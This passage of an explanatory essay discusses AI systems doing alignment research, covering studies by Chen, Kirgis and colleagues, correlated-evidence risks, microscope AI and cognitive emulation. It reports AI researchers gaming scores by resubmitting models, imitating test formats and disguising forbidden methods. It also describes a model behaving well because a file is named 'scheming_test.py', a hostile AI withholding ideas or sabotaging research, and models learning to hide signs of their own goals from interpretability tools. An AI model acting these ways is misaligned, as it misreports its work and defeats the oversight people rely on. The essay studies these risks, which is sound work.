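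For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on a test the AI researchers had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the retrained models did better than the originals in almost every comparison.

Twenty-eight human researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the faults, after working for up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human idea for all seven. But the comparison was unequal, because the people couldn't try out and revise their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose the tests, let AI systems search for promising methods, and then refine the methods those systems find.

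In another trial, the smaller model Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model. An audit of the same kind also guided the search, so the result is weaker evidence about faults the audit misses.

The AI researchers sometimes cheated. Monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 proposals (2.4%). In most of these cases, an AI had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, which one of them called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others had imitated the format of the tests in their training data or disguised a forbidden method. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating they had detected. But the model that reviewed the proposals and confirmed the cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of the AI researchers'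 blind spots.

Kirgis and colleagues gave the same model a much more open-ended task. They asked AI agents to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, writing a new paper good enough for NeurIPS on each. One question was about the personalities that language models can adopt. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, extra computing power for experiments, and access to the internet. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

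They rejected both, giving one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to faulty computing environments. But they gave up their best hypotheses after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

The agents could also ask other AI systems to review their drafts. Their own review program never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of doing better research. This seems to give only limited support to Christiano's view. The AI seemed better at recognising weak work than at producing strong work, but both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally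 good.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approaches. A second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software produced similar failures, so a fault in the first setup is a less likely explanation. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

The table separates what tests could settle in the two studies from what people had to judge.

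| Study | What tests could settle | What people had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | whether scores rose, including on an unseen test | whether the tests captured the faults that matter |
| Chen and colleagues | whether three general abilities survived | whether the training had damaged anything else |
| Kirgis and colleagues | whether the code and experiments ran | whether the experiments justified the conclusions |
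| Kirgis and colleagues | whether others could reproduce the numbers | whether the findings were new and important |

### When the evidence adds up wrongly

These studies support the first step of Carlsmith's plan, because AI can already do useful alignment research when people have good tests. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will be enough for the harder parts. A developer might train an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it learns to design better ones. But to check whether it has, people would need to be able to recognise a better honesty test, which is the ability they lacked.

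People must also combine many results to reach a final judgement about a new AI. Suppose they start with a 50% chance that the AI is secretly pursuing a goal of its own, and ten studies each halve the odds of this. If the studies are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024, so the risk is about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the studies reveal nothing. The risk is then about 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or roughly 5%. People who treated the studies as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 50, even if every result was reported honestly.

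AIs that do research could make such shared errors more common, because copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same assumptions. They can also produce far more work than people have time to examine. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an AI asked to test whether another model is scheming might make a mistake that a human is unlikely to make, such as naming the file "scheming_test.py". The model being tested could then read the name and behave well.

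Scientists can usually recover from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and they had time to discover their mistake. People who wrongly conclude that a very powerful AI is safe may not get another chance. Bowkis and colleagues make this argument without running an experiment, so how often such errors would occur is unknown. Carlsmith also accepts that judging conceptual research may be a serious obstacle, though he thinks experimental work could make people much better at it.

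A hostile AI could also withhold its best ideas or sabotage its research. Carlsmith thinks people might still get good alignment research from such an AI, but calls this option quite scary. People would need very strong ways of checking the work itself, because they could no longer rely on evidence that the AI usually behaves well.

### Putting human understanding first

Two proposals would have people understand the AI's knowledge or reasoning before they rely on it. The first is microscope AI, which the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) and credited to the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. Developers train a network to make predictions, then study its inner workings to find out what it has learned. People use that knowledge to make their own decisions, and the network never has to propose a plan.

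Suppose a network learns to predict which molecules kill bacteria. Researchers look inside it and find that it relies on a chemical feature nobody had considered important. They test the feature in a laboratory and then design a drug themselves. Yudkowsky's argument about checkable outputs applies less directly here, because the aim is to teach people the missing facts before anyone makes a plan.

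Getting those facts out of the network is difficult. Researchers can explain some parts of neural networks, but nowhere near everything a large model knows. Its most useful knowledge might consist of millions of weak patterns with no short description. Hubinger's proposal also requires developers to verify that the network isn't pursuing goals of its own. If they train it until their tools find no sign of this, they may partly be teaching it to hide the signs. Yudkowsky gave the same warning about any method that penalises a system for thoughts people can detect.

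Conjecture, an AI company in London, proposed the other approach in *Cognitive Emulation: A Naive AI Safety Proposal* (2023), by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour. The AI does reason and propose solutions, but in steps that resemble human reasoning, so people can understand why it reached a conclusion and predict where it is likely to fail. Developers would limit how much of the work happens inside networks that nobody understands, without trying to copy a brain.

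An engineer using such a system to design a bridge would see which loads it considered, which formulas it applied and why it rejected other designs. If one step seemed wrong, the engineer could investigate it without judging the whole design at once. With microscope AI, the engineer might learn a new fact about steel from the network but would then have to design the bridge without its help.

Cognitive emulation depends on the visible steps being the ones that produced the answer. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that human words reveal only the surface of human thought, so an AI trained to imitate them would either miss much of what makes people capable or have to develop hidden abilities of its own. If it developed hidden abilities, its explanation could read like human reasoning but leave out most of how it reached the answer.

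Even a complete explanation is hard to check if the AI reasons much faster than people. An AI that reasoned like a person but at the speed of Arbital's copied researchers would produce decades of reasoning every day. People could check a sample of the steps, but they might miss the one that matters. If they asked another AI to pick out the important steps, they would have to trust its judgement.
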